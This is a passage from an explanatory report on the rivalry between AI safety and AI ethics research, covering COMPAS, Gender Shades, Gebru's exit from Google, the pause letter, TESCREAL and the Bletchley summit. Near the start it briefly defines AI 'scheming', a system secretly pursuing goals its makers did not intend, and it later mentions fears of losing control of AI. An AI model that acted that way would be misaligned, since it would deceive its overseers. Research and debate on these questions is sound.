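The separation freed researchers to take up questions that an academic committee would probably have refused to fund. It also let them move fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, told Transformer that three months, about the shortest wait for a conference paper, is like three years in the rest of the world. Researchers who expected human-level AI within a few years saw little point in waiting for reviewers, and many published first on LessWrong or preprint servers. Machine-learning researchers of every kind now also post papers before review.

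Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual academic venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write academic papers, and that nobody wanted to write them. Researchers must win "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the established literature.

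Isolation also affects how reliable results are. Researchers quoted by Transformer compared recent studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with experiments on ape language some fifty years ago. People who had spent years hoping to find language in apes were inclined to see it, and the AI studies come mostly from a small, close-knit group who already expected dangerous behaviour. The critics took the risk seriously and wanted more rigorous experiments.

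Universities have become less wary. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Saphra now calls the subject "super, super hot" among students. Effective altruist donors also pay for much of MATS.

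## How did present-day harms become the critics' subject?

AI safety developed mostly outside universities, with gifts from a few rich donors. Scholars who studied harm from systems already in use found it easier to get started within universities, because older disciplines already offered them questions, methods and jobs. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, writes in Public Seminar that AI ethics is more an amalgamation of perspectives than a distinct field. Much of the earliest work under that name was abstract. Philosophers asked whether a programmer could build a moral theory such as utilitarianism into a machine, or whether a sufficiently complex machine should have rights. The people who made discrimination the field's main subject came from other backgrounds.

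### What the field inherited

The critics drew partly on computer ethics, which Wiener had helped to start. In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum discussed airline reservation software that favoured its owner's flights. They distinguished designers' own prejudices, distortions caused by technical limits, and bias that appears only when people use a system in a setting its designers did not expect. Science and technology studies, which examines how social life and technology affect each other, contributed the habit of asking who designs a machine and whose power it increases. Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" is a classic statement of that approach.

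American civil rights law supplied a standard for judging discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school diploma and passing scores on written tests. The requirements excluded far more black applicants than white ones, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to the work. The court held that the law forbids such practices even when an employer does not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact. The concept suits software well, because a program that never receives a person's race can still produce very different results for different races.

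Critical race and feminist scholars added that averages can hide harm to a smaller group. In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw wrote about black women who had sued General Motors over layoffs. The court considered sex discrimination and race discrimination separately and would not combine them. The women the company had hired earlier were white, so a policy that hurt black women in particular could pass both tests. Crenshaw named this problem intersectionality.

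In 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at a large machine-learning conference in Montreal. Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Two annual conferences, now known as FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), began in February 2018.

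### The COMPAS risk score

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence offenders. One of the most popular tools, COMPAS, then sold by Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica tested it in Broward County, Florida, choosing the county partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people rated in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 whom the county had rated before trial, and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. The reporters checked whether each person faced a new charge within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor offences. They counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

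For the 7,214 defendants with at least two years of records, the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Of those not charged again, share scored higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those charged again, share scored low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those scored higher risk, share charged again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both had the numbers right but drew different conclusions. ProPublica concluded from the top two rows that the score was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was racially neutral because it was right about equally often for both races, as the bottom row suggests.

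The explanation is that the two groups are arrested at different rates. Suppose that police will rearrest 60 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in another. In each group, a test flags two-thirds of the people who will be rearrested, and two-thirds of the people it flags are rearrested. In the first group it flags 60 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is half of the 40 who would not be rearrested. In the second group it flags 30 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is a seventh of the 70 who would not be rearrested. The test performs equally well in both groups by Northpointe's standard, yet someone who would not be rearrested is over three times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

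Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no formula can avoid this. They set three conditions. First, scores must be calibrated within each group, so that among people given a 30 percent risk, 30 percent reoffend whichever group they belong to. Second, people who do not reoffend must have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who do reoffend must also have the same average score in both groups.

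The proof takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *x* the average score of those who don't, and *y* the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means that the score predicts perfectly who will reoffend. The result applies to judges' own risk estimates as well as to software.

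The theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues means somebody has to choose which mistakes matter most. They did not recommend any of the three conditions over the others, and their theorem does not show that COMPAS was fair. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who worked on a rival definition of fairness, told ProPublica that when error rates differ, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. Predictions for white defendants stayed 59 percent correct, and those for black defendants rose from 63 to 69 percent, so a high score no longer meant the same thing for both. Broward County did not change how it used COMPAS.

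The data had two weaknesses. They counted arrests rather than crimes, so if police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, the difference in *p* is partly a product of discrimination. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which made reoffending look more common than it was. This mistake affects the bottom row of the table but not the error rates in the top two rows, on which the charge of bias rested.

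### Faces from six parliaments

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, applied Crenshaw's point to software that guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one standard test collection and 86.2 percent of another, so a company could do well on either and learn little about how its product worked for darker-skinned people.

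For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled a new collection of 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament, and a dermatologist made the final decision on each face's skin type. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company.

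The products were wrong about 6 to 12 percent of the time overall. But the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8 percent at Microsoft, 34.5 percent at Face++ and 34.7 percent at IBM. For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8 percent. Looking only at sex or only at skin colour would have hidden much of this, since Face++ got 0.7 percent of darker-skinned men wrong.

Portraits from the African parliaments were often of lower quality, which could have explained the gap. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose pictures were sharp and whose members varied most in skin type. The pattern was much the same, and all of Microsoft's errors there involved darker-skinned women. They did not establish the cause, but suggested that the companies' training data, which the companies did not disclose, might have contained too few such faces. The study tested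 only how well the software guessed a person's sex, while police use a different function, which matches a face to a name.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on newer versions and found that the three companies named in the original study had cut their overall error by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, misclassified 31 and 23 percent of darker-skinned women. This difference is what one would expect if publicity caused the improvement, though a comparison of five companies cannot prove it.

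### Evidence that comes after the harm

Neither investigation could have happened before the systems were in use. Buolamwini and Gebru needed products that were already on sale. ProPublica needed a county that had already scored thousands of people, a law that opened the records, and two years to see who faced new charges. By then the defendants had long since been released or jailed. This kind of research produces evidence that a court or a newspaper can check, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

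Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, measured the habit across 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025, using language models to classify titles and abstracts. Among ethics papers, 4.8 percent drew on deployed systems and 9.8 percent on data from participants, compared with 0.8 and 1.1 percent of safety papers. Even the ethics shares are small. More than two-thirds of the ethics papers used automated measurements, and a theorem like Kleinberg's can be proved without studying any defendants. Research with people is also hard to do. The experts surveyed for *Studying People to Study AI* complained mainly of too little time, money and access to participants.

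Researchers who trained on such cases tend to ask who has been hurt and where the records are. Those are good questions to ask about a court system or an employer, but they help little with a machine that nobody has built yet. Researchers who rely on them can easily assume that a risk isn't real because it hasn't hurt anyone yet.

### Critics on the payroll

Many of these researchers worked for companies, because companies had the systems and the data and paid well. Hardt was at Google when he, Srebro and a colleague proposed equalising error rates between groups. Gebru was at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* appeared in 2018, and one of the products she had faulted was Microsoft's. Later that year she joined Google, where she and Margaret Mitchell led the Ethical AI team.

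Both sides had something to gain from the arrangement. Researchers could hope to correct a product before it reached millions of people, and Google let them publish. Jeff Dean, its head of research, later said it had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues. Companies gained expertise and some credit for employing their critics. But managers could decide what the researchers published. Whittaker helped organise a walkout by Google staff in 2018 and left the following year, saying the company had told her to give up her work on AI ethics.

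### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and other Google researchers wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, about large language models, which are trained to predict text and now run chatbots. They asked whether these models could be too big in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021).

They began with environmental harm, citing an estimate that training a model with an automated search for the best design had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They asked whether people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English language models. Google researchers, including Dean, later calculated that the carbon estimate was 88 times too high for the search as Google had run it.

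Bender and colleagues also argued that a huge collection of text from the web is not a fair sample of humanity, because some people write far more of it than others. OpenAI had built the training data for its GPT-2 model from pages linked on Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make the sample even less representative. One widely used collection dropped every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", which removed pornography but also pages written by and for gay and transgender people. The researchers wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document.

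"Stochastic Parrots" argued that language pairs forms with meanings, but a model's training data consists only of forms. The title likens a model to a parrot because it joins sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning", and readers supply the sense themselves. The paper warned that people would trust fluent text for which nobody was accountable. It cited a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". It also warned that extremists could use models to fill recruitment forums with imaginary supporters, a forecast of misuse that would have fit in a paper on AI safety.

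Bender and colleagues suspected that the race to build larger models was leading research on language understanding "down the garden path". That suspicion has held up poorly, since larger models went on to do many things that comparing them to parrots would not lead anyone to expect. Their points about data and accountability don't depend on it. For example, a model that understood every word could still repeat the prejudices of the people who wrote its training text.

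### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

Few people expected the paper to cause trouble. According to an account quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, Mitchell thought it was worthwhile but would probably seem boring, and an outside academic who read it called it "middle of the road". Dean knew about the paper by October 2020, when he also gave Gebru a glowing annual review.

In November a senior manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed both her account and Dean's. She wrote that more than thirty researchers had received the draft for comment, and that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before writing the paper. She then got a few hours' notice of a meeting where she learned of the decision. Her manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document,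 but she was not allowed to know who had written them.

Dean told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, instead of the two weeks Google required, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. The reviewers found that it ignored too much relevant research, including work on more efficient models and reducing bias. Members of Gebru's team disputed the rule, saying Google often approved papers at shorter notice.

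They also disagree about how her job ended. Dean wrote that Gebru had demanded the names of everyone consulted in the review and their exact feedback, and had said that otherwise she would leave on an agreed date. Google, he wrote, accepted her resignation. Gebru said that Google fired her. According to Data Center Dynamics, she had told the company that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that if Google refused she would resign after an appropriate time. Google instead ended her employment at once and cut off her accounts. Both sides say that she set conditions and that the dispute began with the paper, as Fortune (2020) reported. Calling her departure a resignation is generous, since Google chose the date.

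Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent days earlier to an internal list for women and their allies, calling it inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. In it, she said they should stop writing documents about diversity, "because it doesn’t make a difference", and advised colleagues to think about what pressure could come from outside the company, such as from the Congressional Black Caucus. So she had lost faith in reform from within before she lost her job, because of how Google treated its black and female staff as well as her paper.

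Thousands of workers and academics signed a letter supporting her, according to SiliconANGLE (2021), and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised to staff for the doubts her departure had raised. In February 2021 Google announced that it would grade executives partly on diversity goals, and Dean said he was sorry for how he had handled the matter, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

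That same month Google dismissed Mitchell, who had publicly criticised its treatment of Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by copying confidential business documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. Fortune (2021) noted that Google still insisted Gebru had resigned. When the paper came out in March, it listed Mitchell as an author under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell", with the affiliation "The Aether".

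Dean's objections to the paper were ordinary, the kind authors answer by adding a paragraph and some references, but Google asked for a retraction. Whatever Google's reasons were, researchers elsewhere in the industry could see that a company might block a paper about its own main technology and withhold the objectors' names from its authors.

### "Ethics washing" and the loss of trust

Critics suspected "ethics washing", an existing term for displaying ethical principles, boards or staff to look responsible and prevent binding laws. Asaro's main examples come from Google. DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board when they sold their company to Google, but Google never published the members' names. According to a leak, Nick Bostrom was a member. Asaro took this to suggest that the board was concerned with superintelligence rather than with Google's use of personal data to sell advertising.

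In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google responded with principles that ruled out weapons, though not military work. Other companies and organisations published their own AI principles, and within a few years there were more than a hundred sets. Asaro objects that the companies' principles were vague and that nobody outside the companies could enforce them.

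The charge is about motives, which are hard to prove. Some managers surely meant what they wrote, and the makers of the face-analysis products fixed much of what Buolamwini and Gebru had found. The complaint that the promises were not binding is easier to check. In 2019 Google announced an outside advisory council on AI and, after protests about its members, dissolved it little more than a week later. Microsoft disbanded an ethics team in 2023, though it kept its Office of Responsible AI. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

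The dismissals at Google gave critics a concrete example to support this suspicion. Researchers could previously regard a job at a technology company as the most practical way to reduce harm, but afterwards, to many, taking one looked like lending the company their reputation. Not everyone agreed. Mitchell went to Hugging Face, another AI company, and plenty of ethics researchers still work in industry. Other critics, including many of the sociologists and lawyers, had never trusted the companies.

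Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021, a year after leaving Google. In *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster*, DAIR promised research free from pressure to put profit before people. Gebru said that AI "needs to be brought back down to earth" because talk of superhuman machines made it seem inevitable and beyond control. DAIR later made the same argument against the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

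### Who pays for AI ethics

DAIR started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations. Rockefeller also funded Black in AI, a network that Gebru co-founded. The foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR to Advance Efforts* describes the network as having 5,000 members in more than fifty countries. Foundations like these had mostly ignored runaway AI, but they had worked on discrimination and civil rights for decades.

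Technology companies also fund research on AI ethics. In 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an institute for ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, and Amazon agreed to share the cost of a $20 million fairness programme with the National Science Foundation. In a 2021 paper that compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla reported that more than half of the AI faculty with known funding at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies. FAccT accepted Google as a sponsor until 2021, when its organisers suspended the sponsorship after the dismissals. Researchers who hope for more of this money may avoid some questions.

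For several years the critics had much less money than AI safety groups. DAIR's first budget was about an eighth of what Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI in a single grant. The gap narrowed in October 2025, when ten foundations, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. The money is also meant for education, culture, democracy and work, so only part of it will reach AI ethics. Some of it comes from the technology industry, since Pierre Omidyar made his fortune by founding eBay.

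By 2026 AI ethics was an established academic subject, though it was no longer growing fast compared with AI safety. Silva counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, a fairly steady 5 to 7 percent of all papers accepted by the ten conferences. Over the same period, safety papers grew from almost nothing to outnumber ethics papers. About two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences rather than at conferences devoted to AI ethics.

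The subjects of those papers differ from what the critics emphasise in public. Fairness and discrimination accounted for 42 percent and privacy for 22 percent. Only 58 of 4,226 papers were mainly about labour, including the people who label data for AI systems, and only 27 were mainly about surveillance and policing. Journalists, lawyers and sociologists do more of the research on these two subjects, and much of it appears in books and reports, which a count of conference papers leaves out. Computer scientists can download a dataset and test it for bias in an afternoon, but to study policing or data labelling they have to persuade a police force or a contractor to give them access.

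## Why did the two camps turn on each other after 2020?

For most of the 2010s, researchers in the two camps left each other alone. Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that people who studied biased software thought they worked in an entirely separate field from people who feared superintelligence. Gebru's experience was similar. At a 2023 event, recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled an acquaintance who had returned more than ten years earlier from an effective altruism conference where the keynote speaker, Peter Thiel, said AI was the most important thing to work on. The acquaintance explained that even a minute chance of a superintelligence wiping out humanity outweighed everything else, because so many people might live in the future.

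Gebru thought this was ridiculous, but it hardly affected her while the people who believed it were on the fringe and many AI researchers laughed at them. By 2023, people from that movement had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic, and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job.

The two camps' dislike of each other was public before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2022, Piper wrote in Vox that they "sometimes stridently dislike each other" (*There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*; passage reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project, *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce*, 2022). Ethics researchers complained that alignment researchers were obsessed with problems that might never arise, and Piper added that the alignment side often didn't know what the ethics side was working on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had just conceded part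 of this, writing that some people who work on long-term policy ignore or minimise immediate harms.

Many alignment researchers regarded much of the ethics work at top AI companies as "glorified public relations" that would not change the technology's direction. Critics of the industry similarly accused companies of ethics washing, but they blamed the managers, while the alignment researchers dismissed the work itself.

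### The pause letter and the authors it cited

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify.

Parts of the letter could have come from a technology critic. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes a passage in which the signers asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, even the fulfilling ones, and wrote that such decisions must not be left to "unelected tech leaders". But there they also asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace humanity.

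Elon Musk signed the letter, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited computer scientists, and more than 30,000 others. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not sign. Some of the early signatures were fake. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that somebody had shared the letter on social media too early, and that people had maliciously added names before the institute could check them.

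The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" as part of the research on AI's dangers, but Margaret Mitchell and Bender, who co-wrote the paper, objected to the letter. Mitchell said that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" and that the letter set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged" on Twitter. Reuters also noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

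The paper's listed authors then issued a joint statement. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so people can recognise it, but thought that talk of powerful digital minds overshadowed them. In their view, harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems, so regulators should make the companies disclose what they build and how they train it.

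Both groups wanted to restrain the companies, and Bender and colleagues had questioned the rush to larger models two years before the institute did. The two groups disagreed about why, and that affects what a government should do. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 makes sense if the danger lies in those models, but it would do nothing about harm from how companies already collect data, use labour and sell their products. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) nevertheless treats the details of this exchange as less important than the "identity-based conflict" it revealed. That seems right about the tone, since readers could easily have concluded that only one side wanted to restrain AI.

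### Hinton's ranking and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. When a CNN interviewer asked him about Gebru, who had also worked at Google, he said her concerns were less existentially serious than machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Whittaker answered that the harms people were already suffering were existential for them.

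Hinton gave a fuller version that summer. According to Häggström, Hinton told Rolling Stone that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but that these were happening now and needed urgent attention. When Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later quoted him, they left out the part about bias and discrimination needing urgent attention now. Häggström calls the cut malicious. Whatever their reason, it made Hinton seem to dismiss problems he had only ranked as less serious.

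On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Hinton, and more than 350 other researchers, executives and professionals (Goudarzi, 2023).

Altman and Hassabis had not signed the letter in March. A pause would have stopped their companies' most important work, whereas a sentence about priorities did not commit them to anything, so it is fair to suspect that this difference affected which one they signed. But it doesn't explain the other signatories, who included more than a hundred professors of AI and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. David Krueger, then an academic at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree on one than on a long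 letter. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that bias and misinformation were also urgent and that societies could manage several risks at once.

News coverage focused on the executives. Gebru objected to hearing about runaway machines from the people who had invested billions in the companies building them. Whittaker called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". In a public debate that June, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (no relation to Google's Margaret Mitchell) called it "just science fiction". Her debate partner, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought fear of AI was holding back progress.

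Signing the statement did not place everyone in a camp. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but that September he co-wrote an essay attacking the "doomsayers", Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023). He and his co-author called hype about hypothetical risks a misguided bet with the future. They used the historian David Brock's term for such fears, "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have compared with the actual agonies of the present.

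### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres went further than calling the fear exaggerated and argued that it came from the same ideology as the wish to build the machines. In *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), Torres reports having been active from 2009 to 2019 in the movement that held this ideology.

They coined the word TESCREAL while writing a paper on the beliefs behind artificial general intelligence (AGI). Torres gave Nick Bostrom as an example of why they needed it. To introduce him properly, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had belonged to the extropian circle, expected the singularity, worked closely with a leading cosmist, had ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. Doing this for everyone in the paper was unmanageable, so they made an acronym of the seven names:

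| Name | What its followers want or believe |
| --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will soon improve themselves far beyond human intelligence |
| Cosmism | Humanity's descendants should spread through space and re-engineer it |
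| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; its centre is LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to find how to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres published "The TESCREAL bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their argument, which starts with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. He and his followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. They date the second to the 1990s, after advances in genetic engineering had made it possible, in theory, to improve people within a single generation.

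Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, a biologist and prominent eugenicist, popularised the word in 1957. Torres said at the Truthdig event that the early transhumanists asked why anyone should stop at producing the best possible humans when they might create a superior species. The extropians took up this hope, and it spread from their circle to the people who first argued for building AGI or warned against it. One of them, Ben Goertzel, popularised the term AGI with a 2007 book and also wrote a cosmist manifesto. Gebru said she had always heard eugenic undertones in AI, but reading Goertzel, who hoped AGI would lead to post-humans, convinced her that the link was direct.

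Gebru and Torres then describe what the seven movements share besides ancestry. Many people belong to several of them. All seven foresee a paradise if things go well, and several foresee the end of humanity if things go badly. Gebru and Torres also find the attitudes of the old eugenicists throughout the community, citing its preoccupation with IQ and its support for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and intelligence. Finally, the movements have rich backers, including Musk, Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

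From this history they conclude that the race to build AGI continues the eugenicists' search for a superior being, even though many of the engineers involved do not share or know about these beliefs. They think this history also explains why some people in the movement want to speed up AI while others expect it to kill everyone. Torres said that both groups want the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to destroy humanity first.

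They trace several harms to the goal of building a machine meant to do everything. Nobody can design proper tests for such a machine, because nobody has specified what it should and shouldn't do. Building one takes enormous amounts of data and energy. And a company that presents its work as protecting humanity can call itself a safety organisation while it sells unsafe products.

### Replies to Gebru and Torres

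Critics of the argument objected first to its method. According to *Against TESCREALISM*, anyone can discredit anything by grouping it with several bad things, as people do when they smear moderate Muslims by association. Some of the people described were also puzzled to be included. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist.

Brennan is more generous in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the term helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without stating. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Yet both believe human minds are not unique and humanity's descendants should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval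 peasant because both accept elections and free speech.

Brennan denies that these shared assumptions amount to a single creed. An effective altruist may accept the arguments about dangerous AI without accepting transhumanism or wanting to settle space. Brennan also thinks that Torres overstates the role of moral philosophy and that the disagreement is mainly about facts. On this view, someone who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whether or not they value people who may live in a million years, while someone who doesn't think so will worry more about climate change.

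The history of the fear supports Brennan. Norbert Wiener drew his 1960 warning from a checkers program and war games, a generation before the extropians had an email list. Hinton and Bengio spent their careers in ordinary academic AI research and became alarmed late, when they saw what the new models could do. Since people came to the belief in such different ways, readers can infer little about whether it is true from the bad origins of one of them.

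Gebru and Torres are more convincing when they explain why people wanted AGI in the first place. Yudkowsky set out to build a superintelligence before he feared one, and donors from these movements paid for the early research. Even Häggström, who opposes them, sees some support for their view in the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement and carried on racing. The link to eugenics adds less. It is relevant to the attitudes of particular people, but the objection that nobody can properly test a machine with no defined purpose is just as strong without it.

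Critics have continued to make the argument to new audiences. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, September 2026) described a "cult of AI" whose beliefs had moved from obscure corners of the internet into SpaceX's pitch to investors. That November, Torres was still urging journalists to learn where their sources' ideas came from.

### The Bletchley summit

Governments quickly took up the language of extinction. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and said his government was looking at it very carefully. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning almost word for word to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026).

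On November 1 and 2, Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The agenda focused on "frontier AI", the most capable general models, and particularly on the danger that people would misuse or lose control of them. Officials from 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration recognising the potential for "catastrophic harm".

Days before the summit, more than a hundred trade unions, rights groups and individuals wrote to Sunak. They called it a missed opportunity and complained that it shut out the communities and workers most affected by AI while giving a few companies too much influence. They wanted officials to discuss people who lose a job or are denied a loan because of an algorithm. The AI Now Institute was invited and one of its directors spoke, so the exclusion was not complete. But the first day had only about a hundred places, and on the second Sunak met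 a smaller group of governments and companies.

The American vice president, Kamala Harris, attended the summit but gave her main speech at the US embassy in London. She accepted that AI might threaten the existence of humanity, but argued that other harms were also existential for the people they affected, such as a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or a family whose young father is imprisoned because of biased face recognition.

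Whittaker had made the same argument against Hinton in May. It is effective because losing your liberty does threaten the life you have. But the word "existential" had been useful because it distinguished dangers to everyone at once from other harms. A government that calls both kinds of harm existential still has to decide how much money to spend on each.

### Who owns the word "safety"?

The same argument broke out over the word "safety" once governments began funding work under that name. Albergotti reported in March 2024 that the new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Google had moved most of an ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to use more precise terms, such as "deepfakes". Others feared that if "safety" came to include diversity in generated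 pictures, conservatives would dismiss it all as "woke AI".

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the narrow definition was the new one. She told Albergotti that academic researchers and company trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition, and that Britain had tried to restrict it to technical problems with future systems.

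Both versions of this history leave out the engineers who used the word "safety" before either camp did. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment, which defines a system as safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli argue that AI researchers have stretched this definition to cover two new kinds of harm, systemic injustice and human extinction. They call this "concept creep", a term from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that "bullying" once meant repeated aggression among children and now includes shunning a colleague at work. If they are right, each camp was accusing the other of misusing a word that both had borrowed from engineering.

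In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would not work on bias. The American government dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name that June.

### Four remarks and Gieryn's three occasions

According to Gieryn, professionals do boundary-work to expand their territory, expel rivals or protect their autonomy. Four remarks from this quarrel show how well those aims fit the dispute.

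Piper reported that alignment researchers told each other that ethics work at the big companies was "glorified public relations". Ethics teams and alignment teams worked in some of the same companies, and both claimed to be making AI less harmful. By calling the ethics work public relations, alignment researchers were excluding a rival, since the label implied that the work only looked like the real thing. The anatomists of Edinburgh had said much the same of the phrenologists. The two groups were competing for positions inside the companies and for the right to say what counted as a serious problem. Piper described the view as a general opinion and did not attribute it to anyone in particular, so it is better evidence of a shared attitude than of an organized campaign.

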